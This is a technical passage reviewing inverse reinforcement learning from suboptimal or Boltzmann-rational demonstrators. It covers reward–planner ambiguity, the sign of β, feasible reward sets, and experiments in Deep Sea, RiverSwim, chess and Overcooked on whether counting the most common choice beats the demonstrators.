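The last pair is an example of a more general reversal. A perfect maximiser of R acts exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R. Likewise, any biased planner with reward R acts exactly like a counterpart that has reward −R and reverses its sign before planning in the same way. Because the two agree in every environment, watching the demonstrator in several environments cannot tell them apart, although it can remove much of the ambiguity in the reward when the observer knows how the demonstrator plans.

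An observer who has to act on the demonstrator's behalf then cannot rule out a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever policy the observer follows, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, for example, the largest loss is 2, and even an observer who tosses a coin may lose 1 on average.

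This ambiguity does not matter to an observer who only wants to copy the demonstrator, since every pair that fits predicts the same behaviour. It matters, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also pointed out, when the observer wants a better policy than the demonstrator's.

### The sign of β

Armstrong and Mindermann work with deterministic policies, but the reversal carries over to the softmax rule. Since βQ = (−β)(−Q), changing the sign of both β and the values leaves every choice probability unchanged. The reversed demonstrator has reward −R, expects to keep minimising its total reward, and chooses worse actions more often than better ones.

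In a reversed Deep Sea, the bonus becomes a penalty of 1 and each move to the right earns 0.01. For an agent that will keep minimising reward, going right from the start is worth −0.28 and going left is worth 0. With β = −5, this agent goes right 80 per cent of the time, as often as the original demonstrator with β = 5 (own calculation, like the other worked figures in this section).

The data therefore carry no information about the sign of β. Suppose an observer begins 90 per cent sure that β is positive and considers every reward as likely as its negative. After a million choices the observer will still be 90 per cent sure. If β is negative, the most probable action is the worst one, so the counting estimator recovers the worst policy.

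The problem grows if the sign of β can differ between states. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 1,024 combinations of signs, and each makes a different deterministic policy optimal. That covers every deterministic policy, so the demonstrator's choices rule out none of them. The counting estimator therefore depends on the usual restriction that β is positive everywhere.

### Whether simplicity helps

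Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as researchers in most sciences do when many fit the data, does not help here. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the simple pairs listed above. Each of those pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing a pair also adds only a few symbols.

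Also penalising long running times changes little, because generating the behaviour of the demonstrator who cares about nothing takes about as long as running the policy. Requiring only the planner or only the reward to be simple doesn't help either, because each of the listed pairs already has a trivial planner or a trivial reward.

This shows that some of the simplest pairs are wrong, but the right pair could be among the simplest too. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the right pair takes much longer to describe. They argue that a reasonable account of a person has to specify the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would classify this effect as an error and include its size, whereas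 in each of the simple pairs the demonstrator's loss is the same everywhere.

But any program that reproduces the behaviour must somehow produce the effect of those digits. The shortest way to do so might be to write down the person's goals and biases and work out what they lead to. The right pair would then be the simplest one, and the pairs derived from it would be slightly longer. If each extra bit of program halves the probability of an explanation, a pair only ten bits longer is about 1,000 times less likely.

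A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, made the related point that the result allows the wrong pairs to exceed the minimum length by a constant, and means little if that constant is large. The reviewer also asked for support for the assumption that the right pair is complex, and raised the paper's score after the reply. Armstrong and Mindermann defend this assumption by arguing that the policy leaves open which of a person's tendencies are mistakes, so a pair that settles the question must contain more information than the policy does. This is plausible, but they have not proved it.

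The reversed pair is harder to rule out by its length. Engineers often describe a controller as minimising a cost, which is the same as maximising the negative of that cost. Neither description is clearly simpler, because which one is shorter depends on the programming language. Calling the number a cost instead of a reward already assumes what the agent is trying to do.

### How people read one another

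People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

One such assumption is that people are usually reasonably good at getting what they want. Another may be that odd behaviour, such as a detour, reflects a change of mind instead of an error. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, participants' judgements best matched a model in which an agent's goals can change.

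People do not always agree on how to explain behaviour or which choice is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles. Some participants in the second study changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

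Assumptions about typical goals can also fail in a particular case. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely hand could beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may be calling because she wants to win money and thinks the cards favour her, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is sensible under either.

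An observer who could inspect Alice's reasoning might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would need to know what each part of her reasoning represents, which is far harder to work out for a brain than for a program with clearly named variables. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's hand would also help, because her two possible goals would then lead to different choices. The observer can infer her goal from those choices only by still assuming that she acts sensibly on it.

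### Tasks with a known reward

An observer can find the sign of β from a task whose reward is known. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than the other and β is either 5 or −5. A single choice of the better action multiplies the odds that β is positive by e⁵, or about 148. With more choices, the observer can also estimate the size of β by dividing the log-odds of choosing the better action by the known reward gap, and then use that estimate to measure reward gaps in other tasks.

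This requires the demonstrator to plan the same way in both tasks. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The observer must also be right about the known reward. Someone who calibrated β on Alice's poker game, assuming she was playing for money, could get its sign wrong.

Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn a whole planner this way, without listing the possible biases beforehand. They simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grid worlds with seven rewarding or penalised squares. Some were optimal, some discounted hyperbolically, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some overestimated or underestimated how reliably their moves would succeed. Each type also had a noisy version that chose actions by the softmax rule.

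The observer's planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. In one method, Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the unknown rewards for 1,000 further policies until it reproduced those policies. Another method, which used no known rewards, first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrators. This method assumes that demonstrators are close to optimal.

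The table shows how much true reward an agent earns, as a percentage of the maximum, when it plans optimally using the inferred reward. The "naïve" demonstrator is like the person who bought a gym membership and never used it.

| How the observer models the demonstrator | Average over all 12 types | Optimal | Softmax | Naïve with softmax noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes it is optimal | 67% | 87% | 9% | 53% |
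| Assumes it is softmax | 80% | 74% | 91% | 77% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Learns both, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 89% | 91% | 76% |
| Learns both, with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The last row shows the ambiguity in practice. Without the near-optimal start, the method earned almost nothing, yet it predicted the demonstrators' actions better than the others did. For the optimal demonstrator, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of actions in new grid worlds, compared with 64 per cent for the same method with the near-optimal start. So accurate predictions are no evidence that the observer has found the right goal.

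Learning the planner also reduces the reward recovered, because the network plans only approximately. With an exact planner and an optimal demonstrator, Shah and colleagues recovered 98 per cent of the maximum reward, about ten percentage points more than either of the successful learning methods. They concluded that a practical method would need to combine learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

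Chan and colleagues later showed why such knowledge can be useful. In one of their examples, a rational person avoids a hole in the ice whichever of two rewards is larger, so the choice doesn't show which one is. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer who knows that the person is an optimist can learn more from their choice than from a rational person's.

### Asking the demonstrator

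A demonstrator could say what they want. If they name their preferred action correctly nine times out of ten, one answer multiplies the odds that they prefer the action they named by nine. A few answers about different choices would determine the sign of β, provided the errors were independent.

But an answer is also behaviour, and the reversed demonstrator would say the opposite of what it wants, just as it does the opposite. The observer therefore has to assume that people are truthful more often than not. This assumption is mild when the question is which of two outcomes someone prefers, but less safe when the question is which of their own habits are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people tend to overlook their own biases and that even the order of the questions can change the values they report.

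People may also find it hard to put a goal into words. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason to learn from demonstrations. Asking specific questions may work better than asking for a full description, as with the robot that names the features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

### Limiting the loss instead of modelling the errors

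Another approach is to assume only a limit on how much reward the agent loses through its errors, and nothing about how they arise. The observer then keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. Researchers call these functions the feasible reward set.

Metelli and colleagues study the case where the limit is zero, so the expert is optimal. A reward is feasible exactly when one can write it as

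r(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − L(s,a),

where V(s′) is the value of the next state at the next step and L(s,a) is the loss from taking action a. The loss is never negative, and it is zero for every action the expert ever takes. It makes no difference how often the expert takes an action, because an optimal expert takes only optimal ones. Applied to a softmax demonstrator, who sometimes takes every action, this method would leave only rewards under which all actions are equally good. It discards the frequencies on which the counting estimator relies.

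An optimal expert's choices show which actions are best but don't usefully limit how much worse the others are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) obtain such a limit by adding weaker experts. Suppose a professional racing driver takes one line through a corner and an amateur takes another, and the observer knows that the amateur's total return is at most ξ below the professional's. If they drive identically elsewhere, the two lines can differ in value by at most ξ.

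A weaker expert narrows the set of possible rewards only if it takes actions that the optimal expert avoids and ξ is small enough to exclude some reward. Getting this extra information also requires more data, especially when the weaker experts spread their choices over many actions and so take each one rarely.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the observer declare an upper limit ε_k on how far each demonstrator k's average discounted reward per step falls below the best possible. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within their limit under it. To give the limits a fixed meaning, Kim and colleagues require the rewards for all state-action pairs to be non-negative and sum to 1.

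Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of feasible rewards, and shrinks it exactly when some remaining reward would put the new demonstrator's loss above their declared limit. This makes demonstrators who do something new useful. A reward that assigns the same positive value to every state-action pair recorded so far, and zero to all others, stays feasible until a demonstrator with a low enough limit spends time on other pairs. If the record covers 100 pairs and the new demonstrator spends 20 per cent of their time outside them, any limit below 0.002 rules this reward out.

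Kim and colleagues also bound how suboptimal the true optimal policy can look under any remaining reward. The bound is low if some mixture of demonstrators with small declared limits divides its time among states and actions much as the optimal policy does. It can also be low when no demonstrator is nearly optimal, as long as every badly wrong reward is excluded by at least one demonstrator's limit.

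However, this does not by itself determine the optimal policy. A constant reward, under which all policies are equally good, always remains feasible, and so do nearly constant rewards. If every limit is at least 0.1, a mixture of 90% constant reward and 10% any other reward stays within every limit, because losses under the other reward are at most 1 and the mixture reduces them to a tenth. That other reward could favour the opposite of what the demonstrators want (own derivation). As long as every limit is above zero, the feasible set therefore contains rewards that favour the wrong policy, though perhaps only slightly.

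The counting estimator is guaranteed to improve on the demonstrator only under the assumption that better actions are more likely. In the earlier three-action example, a demonstrator with β = 5 loses 0.079 on average. Suppose the observer drops that assumption and knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the demonstrator's average loss is at most 0.08. The observer then cannot rule out a reward under which the second action is best by 0.11. Taking the modal action could therefore lose 0.11, while copying the demonstrator can never lose more than 0.08 on average, and no other policy has as good a guarantee.

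Kim and colleagues choose among the remaining rewards by comparing the demonstrators with a policy they assume is much worse, such as acting at random. They select the reward under which the demonstrators beat this baseline by the widest margin. This excludes the constant reward and favours rewards under which the demonstrators do well, so it serves much the same purpose as assuming a positive β.

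They tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid world with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and behaved as if the others did not exist. At most one of the 20 demonstrators would use any given portal, so an observer who simply counted their choices would usually learn to ignore even the useful ones. When scored by the reward inferred from one demonstrator, the true optimal policy fell short of the best possible score by 0.389 on average. With 20 demonstrators, the shortfall was 0.043. For a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

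A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools and made incorrect calls to the others. The model trained with Kim and colleagues' method preferred a correct sequence of calls to a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the model trained with the maximum-entropy method.

The limits are hard to set because measuring how much reward a demonstrator loses normally requires knowing the reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data, but that requires some independent measure of success. A limit that is too tight excludes the true reward, and the guarantees no longer hold.

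## Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

Hao and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both use the counting estimator in their proofs, but their experiments do not test it on its own. Their learners also receive rewards and keep practising after the demonstrations end, so the results measure how much a model of the demonstrator's choices adds to online learning.

### Practising after a demonstration

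In 2023 Hao and colleagues compared three learners on Deep Sea. One ignored the demonstrations. Another treated them as ordinary experience, a record of where actions lead and what rewards they bring. The third, the informed learner, also used the softmax rule to infer values from the demonstrator's choices. Each learner trained for 300 episodes, and the results are averages over 50 simulations.

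Both learners that used the demonstrations generally lost much less reward than the one that ignored them. The informed learner did about as well as the one that treated the demonstrations as ordinary experience when the demonstrator's β was low, but much better when β was high, because the demonstrator's choices then carried more information about value.

The smaller set of demonstrations contained about 24 episodes and the larger about 121. At β = 5, by the joint bound derived earlier, the chance that counting gets any of the ten on-course states wrong is at most about 20 per cent for the smaller set and less than one in a million for the larger (own calculation, like the other worked figures in this section). With the larger set, an observer who only counted choices and saw no rewards would almost certainly have won the bonus as often as the optimal policy, starting from the first episode.

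Tang and colleagues ran larger tests for the revised version of their paper. They used rivers of 6 to 100 states, two grid worlds divided into rooms, and ClusterRing, a one-way ring of state clusters that the agent must go all the way round to earn the large reward. The demonstrations contained five steps for every state-action pair, and each learner then ran for 100,000 steps. Regret was averaged over 20 runs.

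| Problem | Ignores the demonstrations | Treats them as ordinary experience | Also models the choices | IMED-RL, treats them as ordinary experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 25 states | 38,600 | 33,500 | 108 | 314 |
| RiverSwim, 100 states | 38,500 | 38,600 | 202 | 4,600 |
| ClusterRing, 100 states | 5,000 | 3,000 | 213 | 2,000 |
| Grid world, 20 states | 6,300 | 3,200 | 161 | 70 |
| Grid world, 55 states | 4,700 | 3,400 | 760 | 138 |

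The first three numeric columns come from versions of one algorithm. With the usual transition probabilities for RiverSwim, the optimal policy earns about 0.43 per step, while a policy that collects only the small reward earns 0.05. Over 100,000 steps the difference is about 37,800, so a regret near 38,000 means the learner hardly ever collected the large reward.

In the 25-state river, modelling the demonstrator's choices cut regret from 33,500 to 108. But IMED-RL, a different algorithm that explores more effectively, reached 314 without modelling them, so better exploration alone could have produced most of the improvement. In the 100-state river and in ClusterRing, modelling the choices still gave a large advantage. In the grid worlds, IMED-RL, even without demonstrations, did better than the informed learner.

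The demonstrator in the rivers was also more competent than one might expect from its β of 3. Away from the ends of the river, swimming right is worth about 1.86 more than swimming left, so the demonstrator swims right on more than 99 per cent of steps. Since the optimal policy is to swim right everywhere, counting the demonstrator's choices would usually be enough to recover that policy, provided the record covers the whole river.

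A demonstration that stops too early can be worse than none. The 100-step demonstration in the 50-state river, described earlier, led to higher regret than ignoring the demonstrations (42,813 against 38,600). Regret that high means the learner earned practically nothing in 100,000 steps. Even a swimmer who always goes right needs about 163 steps on average to reach the far end, so the learner may have followed the demonstrator away from the small reward and then got stuck where the demonstration ended.

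### Demonstrators who do not fit the model

Tang and colleagues also tested demonstrators that violated their assumptions. Some had a β that varied from state to state, and some had fixed errors in their value estimates. Another also had biased values, but it acted at random 20 per cent of the time and otherwise took the action it valued most. The learner still assumed a softmax demonstrator with a single β. The table shows average regret in the 50-state river.

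| Demonstrator | Models the choices | Same algorithm without the model | IMED-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with one β | 137 | 38,726 | 1,134 |
| β varies between states | 5,978 | 38,544 | 8,342 |
| Biased values | 2,338 | 38,745 | 1,114 |
| Biased values and varying β | 8,993 | 38,605 | 13,859 |
| Biased values, random action 20% of the time | 1,793 | 38,658 | 2,878 |
| Three biased demonstrators, equal number of early steps from each | 5,051 | 39,335 | 37,837 |
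| The same three, random sample of all their steps | 38,532 | 38,538 | 1,171 |

The informed learner did better than the same algorithm without the model in all 15 comparisons, which covered the four individual demonstrators and the balanced mixture in this environment and two others. It did better than IMED-RL in nine of the 15.

Varying β across states raised regret from 137 to 5,978, even though it does not change which action is most probable. One reason may be that some states had a β close to zero. Tang and colleagues drew each state's β from an exponential distribution with a mean of 3, so one or two of the 50 states would typically have a β below 0.1. In such a state the demonstrator swims right only slightly more often than left, and the data include only a few visits to it. Inferring the wrong action in a single state can keep the swimmer from the large reward, because it has to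 pass through every state to get there.

Results varied a good deal around the averages. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 5,978 extends about 4,350 in each direction, and three complete failures in 20 runs would be enough to produce an average of that size.

The last two rows of the table are based on the same three demonstrators but show opposite results. For the balanced mixture, Tang and colleagues took about the first 166 steps from each demonstrator. For the pooled version, they combined all the recorded steps and drew 500 at random.

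A likely explanation is that the two samples covered different parts of the river. Reaching the far end takes about 163 steps, so the balanced mixture consisted mostly of steps on the way there and contained few instances of the large reward. IMED-RL had to learn from the rewards and learned to collect the small one, while the informed learner could infer from the choices that swimming right was worthwhile.

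The pooled sample came from longer runs, in which the demonstrators had spent much of their time near the far end, so it contained many instances of the large reward but few choices from the earlier states. The informed learner failed completely, with a regret of 38,532, compared with 1,171 for IMED-RL. Pooling caused no such failure in ClusterRing or the smaller grid world. An observer who has to discard data should check how many choices remain in each state, because a random sample can leave too few in some states along the route.

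A demonstrator can also lead the learner to the wrong goal. *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations* (Che, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) tests this on a 50-step Deep Sea task in which moves never fail. The demonstrator always went right, but the far corner held a bonus of 1 in one version of the task and a penalty of 1 in the other.

Their algorithm treats the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational. After each ordinary reward update, the algorithm raises the value of the demonstrated action. The increase is larger when the softmax rule gives that action a low probability under the current values, and when the learner is still uncertain about those values. The correction therefore fades as the learner gains experience.

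With the bonus, the algorithm reached the optimal reward after one training episode. With the penalty, it eventually learned to stay away, though the misleading demonstration slowed it down. An algorithm that assumes an optimal demonstrator did very badly with the penalty. The counting estimator would incur the penalty every time, because it receives no rewards that could correct its policy.

Che and colleagues also gave their algorithm one human recording in each of six Atari games. It had the highest average score in four of them, but these averages come from only three runs. In Seaquest it scored 28,546 against 22,388 for the rival method, with standard deviations of about 11,600 and 6,300. In Ms. Pac-Man it scored 3,550 against 4,927. These differences are too uncertain to show how much the softmax assumption helped.

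### Estimating β in practice

The learner in the tests by Tang and colleagues did not know β, so it searched for the action values and the β that together best fitted the rewards it had seen, the demonstrator's choices and its prior assumptions. It repeated the search every 100 steps, adding random noise to the data each time so that it would try different plausible policies. Choices alone determine only the product βΔ, but a learner that also sees rewards can estimate Δ separately and so work out β.

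Hao and colleagues warn that such estimates can be very noisy when β is large and the demonstrations cover only part of the environment. A demonstrator who almost never errs provides little evidence of its exact error rate. As a more robust alternative, they suggest dividing a constant by the entropy of all the recorded actions, since a more random demonstrator spreads its choices more evenly.

This shortcut can fail when the best action differs between states. If left is best in half the states and right in the other half, a perfect demonstrator uses both actions equally often, as does one who tosses a coin, so their overall entropy is the same. Averaging the entropy within each state avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the gaps in value between actions as well as on β.

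An exact estimate of β may not be necessary. Hao and colleagues gave their informed learner the wrong β in Deep Sea, where the true value was 5. Its performance changed little as long as the assumed value was of the right order of magnitude. Assuming a much smaller β caused a large loss, especially with few demonstrations, because the learner treated the demonstrator's choices as almost uninformative. The test measured how much reward the learner earned. An error in β would matter more to an observer who used it to compare rewards measured in different units.

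Dividing the log-odds by a known gap, as described earlier, estimates β more directly and works best with medium-sized gaps. For a demonstrator with β = 2, a hundred choices between two actions give a standard error of about 0.3 when the gap is 1. The standard error rises to 1.0 when the gap is 0.2, because the choices are nearly even and dividing by such a small gap magnifies small errors in the log-odds. It is about 0.7 when the gap is 3, because the demonstrator rarely makes a mistake.

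A single β may not describe a person who takes more care in some situations than in others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes learning β as a function of the state. This fits behaviour more flexibly, but if β can take any value in each state, an observer can no longer compare gaps across states.

### Playing better than the people in the record

Chess offers a more direct test of whether choosing the most frequent action can beat the demonstrators. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks with 50 million parameters to continue records of human games from Lichess. They trained each network only on games by players below a rating limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The records contained the moves and the result but not the players' ratings.

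Such a network assigns a probability to each continuation. At a temperature of 1, it samples from these probabilities, which amounts to behavioural cloning. A lower temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results, which makes common moves more common. With a softmax demonstrator, this is equivalent to dividing β by τ. At a temperature of 0.2, a clone of the earlier three-action demonstrator with β = 1 would therefore choose the best action 69 per cent of the time instead of 41 per cent. At temperatures near zero, the clone takes the most probable action almost every time, as the counting estimator does.

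Zhang and colleagues prove that a clone must act at a lower temperature to outperform its best demonstrator in a simple setting where every demonstrator is equally likely to act in any given situation. Without that change, a perfect clone's reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

Each network played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish to determine its rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with rating limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The network with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players in its training data.

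To see where the improvement came from, the researchers analysed 100 games by the first network against Stockfish's lowest level:

| Temperature | Average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish | Moves that match Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The gain from the lowest temperature averaged about two percentage points per move but exceeded five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often choose reasonable moves and then blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, choosing the most common move avoids most of the blunders.

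Even at the lowest temperature, however, the network chose Stockfish's preferred move less than a third of the time, which would be a failure if the goal were to recover the exact optimal policy. Lowering the temperature still improved play, because in many positions the second-best move is nearly as good as the best.

In chess, unlike in the counting problem, most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data, so the network has no repeated choices to count and must generalise from similar positions. It also writes each move one character at a time. At a low temperature, it picks the most likely first character and continues from there, which may not produce the most likely move. For example, if three knight moves each have a probability of 15 per cent and one queen move has 30 per cent, the queen move is the most likely single move. But the network moves a knight,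 because the three knight moves start with the same letter and have a combined probability of 45 per cent.

Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to the players' errors. The network is never given the board or the rules, so it can output illegal moves, and it loses a game after five failed attempts at a legal one. A lower temperature probably makes illegal moves less common too.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves varied less in the data with the limit of 1500 than in the other two sets. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 with random errors added, while a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisier version of one rated 2000. The errors that remain among better players may be ones they share. But all three networks could also have reached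 the limit of what a network of this size can learn, since the two successful ones both stopped at about 1500. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

To control the errors directly, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and created simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of them. They gave each expert a random false belief about every other fact, which the expert repeated whenever the subject came up. They then trained the language model GPT-2 on ten million paragraphs generated by these experts.

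With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to that of an individual expert. The correct answer could be the most common one because the experts' false beliefs were independent and spread over many wrong answers. If each question had only four possible wrong answers, each would have been as common as the right one, and choosing the most common answer would have been little better than guessing.

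Real experts often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also studied experts who wrote more often about subjects they knew well. With enough such experts, the model again became far more accurate than any of them, even when each knew only a small part of the whole. When experts write this way, the most frequent answer is more likely to come from people who know the subject than it would be if everyone wrote equally about everything.

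### Whether the softmax rule describes people

These experiments show that the most common human choice can be better than a typical individual choice. The evidence is less favourable to the claim that human errors follow the exact softmax formula.

The route-choice study by Bobu and colleagues, described earlier, gives only moderate evidence against the trajectory model. Its baseline, the 47.5 per cent who went left when there was one good path on each side, comes from a separate group of only 40 people, but the reported test treats it as exact. On that assumption, the observed 41 per cent is about 2.5 standard errors from the 23 per cent that the trajectory model predicted. Allowing for the baseline's uncertainty reduces the difference to about 1.9 standard errors.

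Bobu and colleagues then tested how much the choice of model matters for inferring goals. They simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from the trajectory model and another 1,200 from their own model, which gives less weight to similar routes. In both cases, the observer recovered the true goal more reliably when it assumed the model that had produced the data.

They also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee in tasks such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. An observer cannot compare a demonstrated movement with every possible alternative, so it uses a random sample of them. The researchers repeated each inference with ten different samples to see how much the result changed. With one person's demonstration of the laptop task, their model gave more consistent results than the trajectory model when the sample had up to 100 alternatives, and the two were equally consistent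 when it had 300 or more. With all 12 people's demonstrations pooled, the trajectory model was more consistent.

A few unusual demonstrations may dominate the pooled result under the trajectory model, which would make that result stable whether or not it is correct. The experiment measured consistency, not accuracy, because nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* compares how well several models predict a player's next action in recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Neither a standard Boltzmann model nor a model of optimal play did better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens tested. The paper's own model, which assigns probabilities to whole policies, needed no human data in advance and predicted almost as well as a behavior-cloning model trained on other human games. It adapted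 to each player within an episode of less than three minutes.

The standard model here was the entropy-valuing demonstrator discussed earlier, so the result does not directly test a softmax over Q*. Predicting every movement is also a demanding test, because players can often take several equally good routes through a kitchen.

Individual episodes show a more serious problem for counting. In each kitchen, the paper shows a player who returned to the same state several times and repeated the same suboptimal action. The standard model kept predicting a different action, while the adaptive model learned to predict the mistake. The paper presents these cases as examples, not as an estimate of how common such habits are. Where they occur, a longer record of the same player would make the wrong action look more certain.

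In all three kitchens, artificial partners trained with the adaptive model also scored higher alongside a simulated human than those trained with the standard model. Giving the partners a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference. The benefit may therefore have come mainly from practising with a variety of consistent players, although the researchers note that policies with memory are harder to train.

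Evidence from board games better supports the general idea that people choose better actions more often. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) starts with networks that imitate human moves and adds a search that looks ahead for better ones, with a penalty for departing too far from the imitation. In chess, the combination predicted human moves more accurately than the networks alone, and the improvement was larger for players rated above those in the training data. In Go, search also improved predictions of professional players' moves.

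A penalty of this kind leads to the same formula as the earlier model of habits. The results suggest that people's choice of move depends on both how usual and how good it is, and that stronger players deviate from the usual moves toward better ones. The results support the idea that people tend to choose higher-value moves, but not the plain softmax rule, which has no term for habit.

### Checks on a set of demonstrations

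An observer can test some of the assumptions behind counting. The most direct way is to include tasks whose best action is already known and check whether people choose it most often. If they do in all of 20 randomly chosen states, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 60 successes out of 60, the limit falls to 5 per cent. These limits apply only to states like those tested, since people may make different errors in other kinds of task.

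If the gaps in the known tasks are also known, the observer can check whether mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. The table gives the error rates that different demonstrators would show when choosing between two actions:

| Demonstrator | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.3 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with β = 5 | 38% | 18% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Softmax with β = 5 and a four-to-one habit of choosing the worse action | 71% | 47% | 25% | 3% |
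| Acts at random 20% of the time, otherwise optimally | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Counting works wherever the error rate is below half, so it works for the demonstrator in the last row, even though that demonstrator's errors do not depend on the gap. An observer who used the softmax formula to infer values from the same demonstrator's choices would conclude that all four gaps were equal. Counting fails for the demonstrator with a habit when the gap is small.

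Plotting the log-odds of the better action against the gap makes these patterns easier to see. An ordinary softmax demonstrator gives a straight line through the origin with slope β. A constant habit shifts the line up or down, and errors that do not depend on the gap make the line flat. If the points scatter more widely than expected for the number of choices observed, β may vary between states or the demonstrator may misjudge some of the values.

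Even without known rewards, whether errors are random can be tested by comparing the same person's choices on repeated visits to a state. Suppose 60 per cent of all choices in that state are left and 40 per cent are right. If everyone draws independently from these probabilities, two choices by the same person will match 52 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of people always go left and the rest always go right, the two choices will always match. In that case the number of people is a better measure of the amount of evidence than the number of choices.

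Comparing people with one another also helps. If each person independently prefers the wrong one of two actions in a proportion e of states, two people will agree in a proportion 1 − 2e(1 − e) of states. Agreement in 90 per cent of states suggests that each is wrong in about 5 per cent, while agreement in 64 per cent suggests about 24 per cent. However, people who share the same mistakes will also agree, so high agreement is reassuring only if they learned the task separately. Error rates of 5 and 95 per cent produce the same agreement, so these estimates also assume that people usually prefer the better action.

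An observer who can measure performance can follow Zhang and colleagues in lowering the temperature of a cloned policy in stages. If the score rises, favouring common actions is helping, and if it falls, the most common actions are probably wrong in states that matter. In the earlier example with a hidden condition, the clone lost 0.83 per decision and the counting estimator lost 1.4, so the score would have dropped as the temperature approached zero.
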